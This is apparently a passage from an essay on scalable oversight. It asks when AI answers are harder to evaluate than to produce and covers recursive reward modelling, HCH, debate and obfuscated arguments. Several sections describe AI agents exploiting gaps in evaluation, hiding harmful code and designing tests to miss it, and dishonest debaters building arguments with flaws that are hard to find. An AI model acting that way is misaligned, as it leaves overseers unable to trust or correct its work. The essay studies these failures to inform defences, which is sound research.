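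## When is an answer harder to evaluate than to produce?

An answer can be harder to evaluate than to produce if its author knows something the judge doesn't, or if the judge must be sure it has no flaws. Evaluation is also hard when the effects of an answer appear too late, or when people disagree about what a good answer is. These cases matter more for recursive reward modelling than for HCH. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) writes that recursive reward modelling won't work well on tasks where evaluation isn't easier than generation. He thinks that schemes in which a model imitates people who split up a task depend much less on evaluation being easier.

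The 20-town task is about as favourable to a judge as a task can be. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, lists five properties that make it easy to train AI on a task in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025):

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A judge can check any solution in a few seconds.
- A judge can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely matches the quality of the solution.
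- A judge can rank several solutions to the same problem.

The 20-town example has all five if a computer adds up the legs. The speed of evaluation matters because training takes many judgements. According to Leike, OpenAI used about 50,000 human comparisons to train InstructGPT, an early model that learned to follow instructions. These would take one person about 830 hours at one minute each, but 300 working years at 12 hours each, which is roughly the time it takes to read a novel.

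In mathematics, too, an answer is usually easier to check than to produce. On all but a few problems in *Hard2Verify* (2025), language models checked the steps of their own solutions more reliably than they had produced them. Answers can be harder to evaluate than to produce for several reasons, and the remedies differ as well.

### Yes-or-no answers

Suppose a judge asks whether any round trip through the 20 towns is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. If the answer is just "no", she has to settle the question herself. Leike and colleagues propose asking for an explanation in such cases. The same difficulty arises with some longer answers, such as Wei's example of the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as much work to check as to calculate.

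Recognizing a fact can be easier than recalling it, but judges of yes-or-no questions also lose this advantage. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this factual gap between checking and solving from the computational one. Many people can pick a name from a list when they couldn't have recalled it, but a judge learns nothing new from reading the words "yes" and "no".

An explanation is a good remedy when the answer is "yes", because the agent can simply show the route. For "no", there is sometimes a short explanation as well. Each town on a round trip has two legs, one in and one out, and each leg joins two towns. The length of the trip is therefore half the total of the two legs at every town. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the distances from town i to its two nearest neighbours, then

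length of any round trip ≥ ½ × the sum of (aᵢ + bᵢ) over all the towns.

If the right side comes to 1,010 kilometres, no trip can be shorter than 1,000, and the judge only has to look through a table of 190 distances to confirm it. If the right side comes to 940 and the shortest trip is 1,005, the answer is still "no", but this explanation doesn't prove it, so the agent needs a better one.

When the answer to "Is there a route through these towns shorter than a given length?" is "no", there may be no short proof of it. If every "no" to questions of this kind had a proof that a program could check in polynomial time, then so would every "no" to any problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that some of those have no such proof, although nobody has shown this. The full table from the Held-Karp method is always a valid proof, but for 40 towns it has about ten trillion entries.

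There is a better remedy for another yes-or-no question, whether a large number is prime. Refuting a claim that it is prime by finding a divisor can be extremely hard. But in some statistical tests, each round catches a number that isn't prime with a probability of at least 3/4, so after 20 rounds the chance of missing it is below one in a trillion. Leike points out that people can understand why such a test works and accept the result as sufficient evidence, even though it doesn't give them a divisor.

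### Answers built from hidden information

Suppose the task is to name a number that is the product of exactly two primes. An agent can choose 83 and 97, multiply them, and answer 8,051. A judge who receives only 8,051 might try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would find a factor on the 23rd attempt. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no published method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

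The judge can solve this problem by asking the agent for the factors. The agent already has them, so supplying them takes no extra work. The judge can then multiply them and test whether each is prime. The task was easy for the agent because it started with the primes and multiplied them, and the judge can now do the same.

Leike gives similar examples from cryptography. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. The judge can get around this by asking for the picture and the key. It is also easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is yours. When Leike used the signature example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), an audience member replied that digital signatures are the opposite, because anyone can check them but forging one requires a secret key. So a task that is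 hard to judge in one form can be easy to judge in another.

The remedy fails if the agent can't put what it knows into words. Leike imagines an agent that writes a program that works only if a certain number is prime. The agent's intuition that the number is prime is reliable, but it has no evidence. An assistant can point out that the evidence is missing, and the judge has to reject the program, whether the agent was right, mistaken or trying to insert a bug. This protects her from the bug, but she may have to use a much slower program or have people do the task.

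### Claims that nothing is wrong

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives the example of writing a computer program that eventually stops. This takes seconds, since a program that prints "hello" and ends is a good answer. But no general method can check every answer, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

Wentworth uses this example against the argument from complexity theory. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ supports only the claim that checking is easier than solving for such problems. This is a weaker claim than people often draw from it.

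Christiano thought the example depended on borderline cases. If someone asks him for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, he can make one that is twelve inches tall. If someone hands him a pile of 6.0000001 inches, he would need very precise instruments and a clear definition of "tall" to judge it, but he can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, if he asks for a program that stops and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the rules of arithmetic, he can say "try again".

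*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes the same effect more generally. As the number of right answers grows, producing one becomes easier, while a judge may have to separate right answers from wrong ones that closely resemble them. But having many right answers doesn't always make judging hard. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, and a judge can recognise an odd number from its last digit.

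Wentworth replied that asking again helps less if the author is working against the judge. A judge asks for a taller pile only when she notices that she is unsure. An adversary looks for a wrong answer that she will feel sure about, so her check has to work for every input to be safe from every adversary. He thinks people overlook this because, in the cases they know best, a check can miss some problems. For example, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, but only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If the penalty for missing one were death, he expects that almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if the penalty for an error were the same.

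A judge can narrow the range of inputs by accepting only answers in a form she can check. She could require programs with no loops and no functions that call themselves. Every line of such a program runs at most a fixed number of times, so the program must stop. A commenter on Wentworth's post about the halting program noted that websites do something similar. It is hard to tell whether raw HTML (the code of web pages) is harmless, so most sites let users write only in a simpler format that can't do much harm. These rules exclude many good answers, and the ban on loops excludes nearly all useful programs.

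### Confirming a flaw and ruling flaws out

Security is a more practical version of the same problem. Christiano agrees that verifying that an arbitrary piece of software is secure is much harder than writing secure software. He says this is because an attacker can hide a weakness in one place, while a defender has to watch every place. But he thinks assistants largely solve the problem, because it is usually easy to confirm a correct claim that a particular weakness exists. Leike makes the same argument about ordinary bugs. If an assistant says which input causes the error and which line is responsible, a person can check that line instead of searching the whole program.

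Critics reply that confirming the flaws an assistant reports doesn't establish that there are no others. One commenter describes a loop in which the AI reports a problem, people fix it, and the AI reports the next one. This loop may never produce a program that does exactly what people intended, with grounds to believe that it does. The commenter adds that two flaws may each be easy to fix alone but hard to fix together. For example, a medical test can avoid false alarms by always returning "healthy" or avoid missing patients by always returning "ill", but it is much harder to build one that avoids both errors.

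The two sides are talking about different statements. In symbols, a report of a flaw has the form

∃y flaw(y),

and the judge can confirm it by looking at one y. The claim that the program is sound has the form

∀y not flaw(y),

and no single y can confirm it. When an assistant finds nothing, the judge has some evidence for the second statement, and how much depends on the assistant. Suppose half of all programs contain a serious flaw, and the assistant finds nine out of ten of these without raising false alarms. If it reports nothing, the chance that a flaw remains is

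0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If authors hide their flaws so well that the assistant finds only one in five, the chance that a flaw remains when the assistant finds none is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. Christiano thinks a "meaningful probability of being caught" is all that people need when they delegate work to AI. That is plausible if an agent loses more by being caught than it gains by getting away with a flaw, and if one undetected flaw isn't a disaster.

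Christiano asked for an example of software with a weakness that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples if they existed, so the lack of them is very weak evidence. He added that juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that ordinary people can't always verify a fault in one lawyer's case even when another lawyer exposes it. Another commenter thought that juries probably go wrong for other reasons.

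Christiano proposed looking for weaknesses that are hard, but not impossible, to confirm. If some weaknesses were impossible to confirm, others should take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours, and people could find those. In software, someone can also prove that a weakness exists by breaking into the system, even if nobody can follow their reasoning. Christiano had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that does something harmful, and found them relatively easy for laypeople to recognise once someone had pointed out the trick.

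This is decent evidence about programs short enough for a contest. In larger programs, a judge may need help to confirm a flaw. Leike mentions a bug that an assistant can demonstrate only with a complicated test case, so the judge needs a second assistant to check the test for mistakes. He describes the work people can supervise with one assistant as work with no flaws they could confirm if someone pointed them out. Research can meet that standard and still be wrong if it has a flaw they couldn't confirm.

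A flaw in a proof can be very hard to find even if it is easy to confirm once found. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kempe wasn't trying to hide a mistake, but mathematicians generally accepted his proof for eleven years before Percy Heawood found one. Other mathematicians could then confirm that the proof failed and that it established the result only for five colours.

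### Work that is as hard to specify as to do

For some tasks, a judge can't check an answer until she has worked out exactly what she wants. Wentworth gives the example of hiring a contractor to write part of an app. Software tools can prove that a program meets a specification, but somebody first has to write the specification in a formal language. He thinks that in practice this takes at least as much work as writing the program, and that this is the fundamental reason hardly anyone uses these tools.

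The best fridge to buy can be just as hard to specify. Suppose Wentworth wants the fridge that is best by his own long-term values. He doesn't know how to write a test for this, and couldn't even with a perfect simulation of himself, because neither what he says nor what he buys matches those values exactly. If an AI gave him a formal proof that one fridge was best, he could check the logic but not whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right. A commenter replied that complexity theory doesn't apply to such a task. If Wentworth could write a function that scored each fridge, he could score them all and choose the highest, but he can't write one, and more computing power wouldn't help.

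Wentworth argues that in most fields an expert's work is no easier to judge than to do, since most of the difficulty lies in knowing which questions to ask. Someone who isn't a programmer can see that an app works today, but she may not think to ask whether the next programmer will be able to understand or change the code. This is a problem for decomposing evaluation because the judge decides what to examine.

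But a judge often doesn't need a complete specification. Wei points out that anyone can tell whether a website like Instagram is working properly, although it took a team of engineers years to build. Preparation also makes judging easier, because someone can write a thorough set of tests once and then use it to check any number of programs in seconds. Christiano likewise thinks that judging software is easier than writing it if the judge can use the software, have its author explain it and ask the author for good tests.

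It could be dangerous for a judge to run the program, though, if an AI wrote it and may have hidden something harmful inside. Leike thinks rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding the hidden flaw. Tests and explanations from the same AI are of limited use, since it could design them to miss the flaw.

Another reply, from a critic of Wentworth's, is that people can fail to notice a fault in something even when making it themselves would be no easier. Wentworth has often had a sore neck from a badly arranged desk and needed some time to work out why, which shows that evaluating a desk isn't easy. To show that evaluation is harder than production, he would have to find it easier to build a better desk than to find the fault in this one. The critic's distinction is sound, but a judge who is better at evaluating than at producing may still not evaluate well enough.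 If the judge rewards an agent only for the qualities she can see, training gives the agent no incentive to provide the others.

### Effects that come too late or can't be traced

Wei observes that it takes seconds to propose a new diet, such as "Eat only bison and broccoli", but years to find out whether it is good for people in general. The judge may know exactly what she wants, which is for people on the diet to live longer and have fewer illnesses, but she can't observe this in time to use it as a training signal.

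Some effects are hard to trace to their causes even after they appear. Wentworth describes a product that works only if 100 workers all do their parts correctly. One of them makes a connector as well as he can, and the product fails. Nobody can tell from the failure whether the connector was good, so the judge doesn't know what to reward next time. Finding out which parts were faulty would be a large and expensive project in itself.

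When buyers can't judge quality, sellers can do well without making a good product. Leike notes that many nutritional supplements don't have the benefits or ingredients their makers claim, and some contain unhealthy contaminants. Testing them takes expensive laboratory equipment, so most buyers just take them and see how they feel.

When the effects of a diet or drug will take ten years to appear, a judge can still check an explanation of why it should work. Engineers evaluate bridges this way, without waiting for one to collapse. But the method relies on a theory that people have already tested. Leike considers a drug designed by an AI that predicts biological processes in great detail but can't explain its predictions. People with equally capable assistants couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without a trial, and a trial wouldn't reveal side effects that develop very slowly. He concedes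 that in this case assisted humans would be no better at evaluating drugs than the AI is at designing them.

Training could still use real outcomes if there were enough of a safety margin to wait for them, but it would be slow, and people would have to take the drugs. If the delay or risk is unacceptable, Leike's policy is to reject answers without evidence, which here means rejecting drugs that may have been excellent. HCH has an advantage here only if people in the tree can work out a safe drug through reasoning they can explain, and that explanation would also help a judge.

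### Fields without agreed standards

Capable readers can study a philosophical argument for a long time and still disagree about whether it is any good, even though they don't have to wait years for results. Leike accepts that evaluation in philosophy is often much harder than in technical research, and isn't sure that evaluating philosophy is always easier than generating it. He finds it easy to imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that persuades many people and is very difficult to refute. False claims about mathematics, algorithms or data are harder to make persuasive. Economic policy may have the same problem as philosophy. When asked how well human institutions evaluate difficult work, Leike said he didn't know whether we have a good system for telling which policies are good.

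Christiano is more optimistic, and thinks philosophy papers and ideas about alignment are meaningfully easier to evaluate than to produce, particularly if their authors have to justify them convincingly. In a separate discussion of how well people can judge alignment proposals, a critic of Leike's view argued that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and cited the history of philosophy and cryptography. Christiano replied that recognising a good cipher is clearly easier than inventing one, even though people often make mistakes.

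The critic then questioned how to count the work of evaluation. Cryptographers spent decades discovering the kinds of attack a cipher must withstand. The critic roughly estimated that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took a tenth as much effort once they had that knowledge. Evaluating a cipher looks easy today because cryptographers have already done most of the work of learning how, and even now nobody can prove that AES is secure. In a young field, the judges may still have most of that learning to do.

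Peer review provides some figures. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write by Leike's estimate, and four reviewers might spend 12 hours on it between them. When the conference gave the same papers to two separate committees, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike considers this remarkably high given how little time the reviewers spent. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree

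0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%

of the time. The reviews therefore contain real information, though less than the 77% suggests. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since they may share the same blind spots.

Leike hopes to have AI do most alignment research, which he thinks requires evaluating the research to be easier than producing it. He argues that if it weren't easier, even human researchers would struggle to make progress, since someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. A critic replied that human researchers may make honest mistakes, but they are unlikely to have selected their proposals for looking safe while being unsafe. Readers can therefore rely partly on a human researcher's good faith, which they can't assume in an AI trained to please them.

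One response to this difficulty is to start with the parts of a field that have clearer standards. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in a talk on automating alignment that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. His essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes having AI do a huge amount of the work that is easier to evaluate first, then using the results to help automate the remaining conceptual research. Leike suspects that people need to solve fairly few new philosophical problems to prevent the most serious risks. Some of the others, such as which beings deserve moral consideration, could wait.

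A rough standard also has some value. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), using a judge to select answers when no exact check exists raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that the selected answer is correct. That may be enough for a short story, but it is much less reassuring for an argument that a powerful AI system is safe.

### Letting the judge rerun the generator

One commenter on Wentworth's example offered a general argument that evaluation can't be harder than production. Suppose a method finds a proof whenever one exists, and reports failure otherwise. The judge then doesn't need to be given a proof. She can run the method herself and answer "yes" if it finds one, so checking takes only as long as finding.

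When a question has only one right answer, the same trick works on the answer itself. The judge runs the generator G on the question Q and compares:

accept the answer a if a = G(Q).

Someone who can generate the correct answer can check a proposed one by running the generator once and comparing the two answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* makes this argument and adds that the reverse doesn't hold, because someone who can only check answers may have to try every possible one before finding the one that passes.

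When a question has many right answers, rerunning the generator may not help the judge evaluate a particular one. A program that multiplies two random primes might produce 8,051 the first time and 7,957 the next, and the second number doesn't help her evaluate the first. If the program made its choices with N random bits, she might have to try 2ᴺ settings of those bits to find the one that gives 8,051. She could ask for the bits that the agent used, but that amounts to asking for the factors.

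Where the argument does apply, it limits how much work judging takes, but this limit is little use to recursive reward modelling. The judge needs a generator she can trust, and a second copy of the agent may repeat the first copy's mistake and so appear to confirm it. She needs her own way to produce the answer, such as a tree of people or a model trained to match one. Once she has that, she could train the agent on her own answers, so decomposing evaluation no longer has an advantage. The judge in Hubinger's proof that recursive reward modelling can copy weak HCH also produces her own answer. For questions that nobody can already answer, there is no trusted generator to rerun.

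A judge with a real way to check an answer doesn't need to be able to produce it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a version of this for a type of reward model that is itself a language model and scores an answer by how much more likely it has become to write that answer since training began. Such a model can rank right answers above wrong ones by a fixed margin after its chance of writing a right answer has grown by at most a constant factor. Suppose that factor is ten and the model starts with a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a valid round trip through a large network. After training, its chance is one in a hundred billion, so it is still useless for finding valid routes even though it can tell them from invalid ones. Recursive reward modelling has its advantage on tasks like this, where a model can learn to judge without learning to produce.

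### The strong and weak versions of the claim

Leike distinguishes two versions of the claim that alignment proposals are easier to evaluate than to generate. In the strong version, people can tell all the good proposals from the bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If that were true, ordinary reward modelling without assistants would be enough in principle. Leike thinks the strong version is probably false, though he isn't certain it will fail for the first AI systems that can do useful alignment research.

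The weak version is that people with AI assistance for both tasks are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. Recursive reward modelling relies on this version, and Leike is fairly optimistic about it. But this version could be true even if assisted people often accepted bad proposals. One commenter in a related discussion agreed that verification is much easier than generation but didn't think it was generally easy enough.

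In the strong version, Leike allows people to reject good proposals as long as they never accept bad ones, because more computation can make up for the first mistake. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 proposals, of which ten are sound. A strict judge accepts one of the ten and none of the others. If she wants ten sound proposals, she can have the agent write 10,000. A lenient judge accepts all ten, along with 5% of the 990 unsound ones. She ends up with about 60 proposals, of which only one in six is sound, and she can't tell which. Let p be the share of proposals that are sound, and let s and u be the rates at which a judge accepts sound and unsound ones. The share of accepted proposals that are sound is then

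ps / (ps + (1 − p)u).

The number of proposals doesn't appear in this formula, so the lenient judge gains nothing by asking for more.

The strict judge's method works only if she accepts at least some good answers of the kind she needs. If she rejects every program with a loop, she will never get a program that needs a loop, however many programs the agent writes. But she knows what her rule excludes, so she can decide whether to relax it.

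A bad answer that the judge accepts may do harm before anyone discovers the mistake. If the judge's verdicts are also used to train the agent, the agent learns to write more answers like it. About 50 of the 60 proposals that the lenient judge rewards are unsound.

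## Does decomposed evaluation still work when the answer was optimised to pass it?

Decomposed evaluation can still work on answers optimised to pass it, but it is less reliable than tests on ordinary answers would suggest. Recursive reward modelling can achieve more than decomposing generation because the agent is trained to use any method that earns a high score. Training can therefore find ways to exploit a gap in the evaluation just as it finds good ideas, even if nobody intends to deceive.

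### What selection does to a good check

The lenient judge, who accepted 5% of unsound proposals, was in trouble because sound ones were rare. A much stricter judge has the same trouble if good answers are rarer still. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and she accepts every good answer and only 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 good ones and 999 bad ones pass. The share of accepted answers that are bad is

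999 / (999 + 100) ≈ 91%.

If one candidate in ten were good, only 8% of the answers that passed the same check would be bad. If one in 1,000 were good and the judge wanted 90% of the accepted answers to be good, she could wrongly accept only about one in every 9,000 bad answers. So the harder it is to come up with a good answer, the stricter the check has to be.

Training then changes the mix of answers. Suppose the agent learns to write only the kinds of answer that passed, in the same proportions. The share of good answers rises from 0.1% to 9%, so training has helped. But the check, which caught 99% of bad answers before training, now catches none, even though the judge is as careful as before. Her 1% error rate depended partly on the original mix of answers, so it's a poor guide to how she will do once the agent has trained against her.

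Something similar happened in Atari games when Ibarz and colleagues (2018) froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game fell sharply. Reward modelling is meant to avoid this by training the reward model and the agent together, and agents have learned Atari games and simulated movement well from learned rewards. But the user still has to recognise a loophole when she sees one. Leike and colleagues, who reproduce the Atari result, call the problem "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

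In the ideal version of HCH, people work out answers and pass them up the tree, and nobody selects the answers for being convincing. Training by imitation keeps this property. As the alignment researcher Beth Barnes explained on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021), the end point of this training is a single model that imitates the whole tree. Training doesn't reward such a model for making a wrong answer persuasive, because it is trained to reproduce what the people actually said.

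In HCH, answers are optimised to pass evaluation when the distilled model learns from reward rather than imitation, which is the setup Christiano usually has in mind. Training then reinforces anything that raises the model's score. If the score measures similarity to an answer that people have already worked out, the model can exploit only flaws in the similarity measure. If an assisted human rates the model's own answer, the evaluation is as open to exploitation as in recursive reward modelling. A brute-force search inside the tree has a similar effect without any training, because it also selects whatever passes a check.

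Christiano has pointed out that iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling rest on different arguments. The case for iterated amplification depends on HCH giving good answers. Leike's case for recursive reward modelling depends instead on a claim about attack and defence, roughly that a team of weaker agents can keep a stronger one in check.

### Aspects that nobody assesses

A judge who breaks an evaluation into parts may leave one out. Leike and colleagues warn that the new agent might then optimise the missing part in an arbitrary direction, which in practice means an undesirable one.

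Say an agent has ten hours to spend on a program, and each hour adds one point to either its speed or its readability. The program's value to the judge is speed times readability, so the best split is five hours each, for a value of 25. If the judge's breakdown of the evaluation covers only speed, the highest-scoring program has a speed of 10 and a readability of 0, so it is worth nothing to her. Training the agent harder makes this worse, because an agent that hasn't yet learned to maximise speed might leave the code fairly readable by accident.

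Overlooking an aspect of the answer does less harm when generation is decomposed. People who write a program in small pieces may never discuss readability, but they will probably use sensible names out of habit. An aspect that everyone forgot ends up roughly as people usually leave it, which is seldom extreme even if it isn't often ideal.

As a remedy, Leike and colleagues propose applying recursive reward modelling to the breakdown itself. One agent proposes a way to divide the evaluation, and another, the critic, suggests aspects it omits. The user only has to decide whether a suggested aspect matters, which is much easier than thinking of it. But when the critic has nothing to add, the breakdown deserves only as much trust as the critic. Leike and colleagues also suggest rewarding a breakdown according to later real-world outcomes. That could reveal an omission that no critic would have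 thought of, provided the results arrive in time and people can trace them to the breakdown.

### Mistakes that build up across levels

Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modelling to a company in which managers evaluate only their direct reports, with help from other teams. As the company grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the details to systems she has come to trust. So it matters a great deal whether a small mistake in a lower team stays small.

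If each level makes an independent error 2% of the time, and any error spoils the final judgement, ten levels leave

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

of judgements correct. This assumes that errors neither grow nor shrink on the way up. To allow for both, let eₖ be the share of wrong judgements at level k, and let c be the number of new errors that each error at one level causes at the next:

eₖ = 2% + c × eₖ₋₁.

If every level corrects half the mistakes it inherits, c is 0.5 and the error rate settles at about 4%, no matter how many levels there are. If c is 1.5, almost every judgement is wrong by the eighth level. Leike and colleagues leave open which value is closer to the truth, and the argument by induction for trusting the last agent depends on the answer.

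Two proposed ways to dampen errors are to use several agents at each level and to train agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. If three agents err independently and decide by majority vote, a 2% error rate falls to about 0.12%, and 98.8% of judgements are still correct after ten levels. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and training favours answers that exploit a mistake all three agents share. We therefore can't use an average error rate to predict how often the agent producing the answers will learn to cause such a mistake.

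Errors also accumulate in HCH, since one person misreading a distance can spoil every answer above it in the tree. But imitation does not reward the distilled model for seeking out the questions that people misread.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the cases so far, a good enough assistant could solve the problem by pointing to the flaw. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that this may be impossible even when everyone involved knows that a flaw exists. They had been testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions, changing the rules several times to deal with evasive or ambiguous answers. They then found that a dishonest debater could often produce a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

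Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. An argument that it has no factors could have two steps, one claiming that there are none below some number X and the other that there are none above it. At least one step must be false. An opponent who could always tell which one could factor the number by repeatedly dividing the range. In the earlier game of counting primes, Bob could always identify the half in which Alice had made a mistake because the proof assumed that both had unlimited computing power.

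Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge, since an argument about factors looks very different from a proof that a primality test works. They were more worried about physics, where the wrong arguments looked like the right ones. They thought that for every physics question they had been studying, someone could construct an obfuscated argument that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

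Random checks rarely find a single false step in a long argument, so the judge sees almost the same thing whether the argument is sound or flawed. One side presents the argument, the other says it probably contains a mistake somewhere, and every step that anyone examines looks fine. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, each already about 30 steps long. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably asking too much.

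An expert may feel that an argument is taking a suspicious route. One reader proposed debating that suspicion separately. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but the expert's reasons may come from having solved many similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check. An honest argument can also differ from the way its author reached the conclusion, so a mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty.

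In decomposed evaluation, a judge who accepts long arguments in which her assistants find no flaw may reward obfuscated ones. If she rejects all such arguments, she also loses the correct answers that can't be justified in any shorter way. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many. Debaters limited to polynomial time would reach only the complexity class MA, which is roughly NP with a verifier who can make random choices, whereas researchers had hoped for PSPACE or more.

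Decomposing generation has an equivalent problem. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and the model's guesses then go into the final answer. People can't always tell the resulting tree of subquestions from a good one without unpacking all of it. When the model is trained by imitation, bad splits happen by mistake, but a reward for convincing the judge can make them more common.

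Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that he didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a big blocker for a while on the tasks that interest him most. Christiano has since said that he saw little sign that they were yet a practical problem for systems modestly better than people. But he doubts that debate or iterated amplification can scale up indefinitely without major new ideas, in large part because of obfuscated arguments. Their near-term optimism is reasonable as a forecast about the next few systems, though the lack of trouble so far is weak evidence for it. One researcher who works on debate thought that most experiments since 2020 had been too small or too shallow to detect the problem.

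### Writing out the whole argument

One technical answer is to make the agent write down every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* calls a debate doubly efficient if both debaters can do their part in polynomial time and the judge needs far less time than that. In the simplest protocol that allows cross-examination, one debater writes out the full argument, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Because every step is written out and small enough to check, an opponent who knows that a flaw exists can also find it.

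*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves that the honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, because the debaters predict what people would say and only the disputed step goes to a person.

The paper illustrates a version for cases where human judgements vary, using a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One model works through the studies and leaves one out because it predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in the study's method. If the other model objects, human raters look at that study. The first model wins if close to three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

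This version requires that small shifts in opinion don't decide the outcome. If the chance that people say "yes" changes by at most δ on every question, the chance of the final verdict must change by less than Kδ, for some K that isn't too large. The number of judgements grows with K². Even with K = 1, an objection in the published protocol leads to about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. The theorem therefore describes how the number of judgements grows, and a practical version would need much smaller constants.

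Brown-Cohen and colleagues show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits when the debate is about a computation made up of s simple logical operations. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the operation the objector has named and three give its two inputs and its output. Their most general result covers everything that efficient debate can decide, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address flaws that real debaters can't find.

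Writing everything out requires somebody to be able to produce a complete argument that people could check with enough patience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a short computation by an AI may correspond to a human-readable argument too long for the AI to write. For recursive reward modelling, this requirement removes part of the expected benefit of free training, because an agent can find its answer by any method but must also supply the full working for the answer to count. The theorem also assumes that the debaters predict human judgements very accurately, and that those judgements are a sound standard.

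### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the argument short by exploring only one path through it. Their protocol gives the two sides different jobs:

1. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
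3. Alice chooses one subclaim to pursue, and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. She breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

Alice also earns an initial reward according to how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate. After that, her expected reward in each round is

w × direction × (new estimate − old estimate),

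where the direction is +1 if she said that the old estimate was too low and −1 if she said it was too high. The new estimate is the one implied by Bob's probabilities for the parts, and in the last round human judgement replaces it. If Bob gave a claim 60% and his figures for its parts imply 90%, Alice gains 0.3w for having said "too low". Bob loses whatever she gains.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If an argument depends on all ten of its subclaims, and one is false but nobody knows which, Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. His estimate for the whole argument is then zero. Alice has to show that one of these figures is wrong, but whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats this one level down, he is off by about one point, so she can earn very little this way.

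But a dishonest Bob could say the same about an honest argument in which all ten subclaims are true. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both. An honest Alice needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. For ten subclaims that must all hold, ρ is 10. They give a more stable example, a claim that most studies find a drug effective when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

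The theorem guarantees that Alice does well against any Bob if she is honest, has a stable argument and knows the answer to each subclaim. It also guarantees that if she is dishonest, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can keep her average reward low, even if her argument is unstable. So the protocol needs stability to accept correct answers, but not to resist wrong ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking delicate arguments, such as mathematical proofs, separately by computer.

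In the proof, Bob's size grows by a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is about 4,000 for four subclaims and a billion for ten. Stability usually comes from having many independent pieces of evidence, and considering them all at once takes a lot of computation. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him by a procedure that nobody could run, because every step needs the true answers. Ordinary training would have to find him instead. The guarantee is also only about average rewards, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question.

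The July 2026 revision corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability differently. Barnes admired the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. The problem in 2020 was telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. I think she is right that this limits which arguments the protocol can handle, although rejecting unstable arguments is still safer than accepting them.

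Stability resembles the robustness that Chen and colleagues require for a single prover. They must also handle a prover that changes its account after learning which parts the verifier will check, so they make the prover send a checksum, a short summary computed from all its recorded answers, before the checking begins.

### Training the critic alongside the agent

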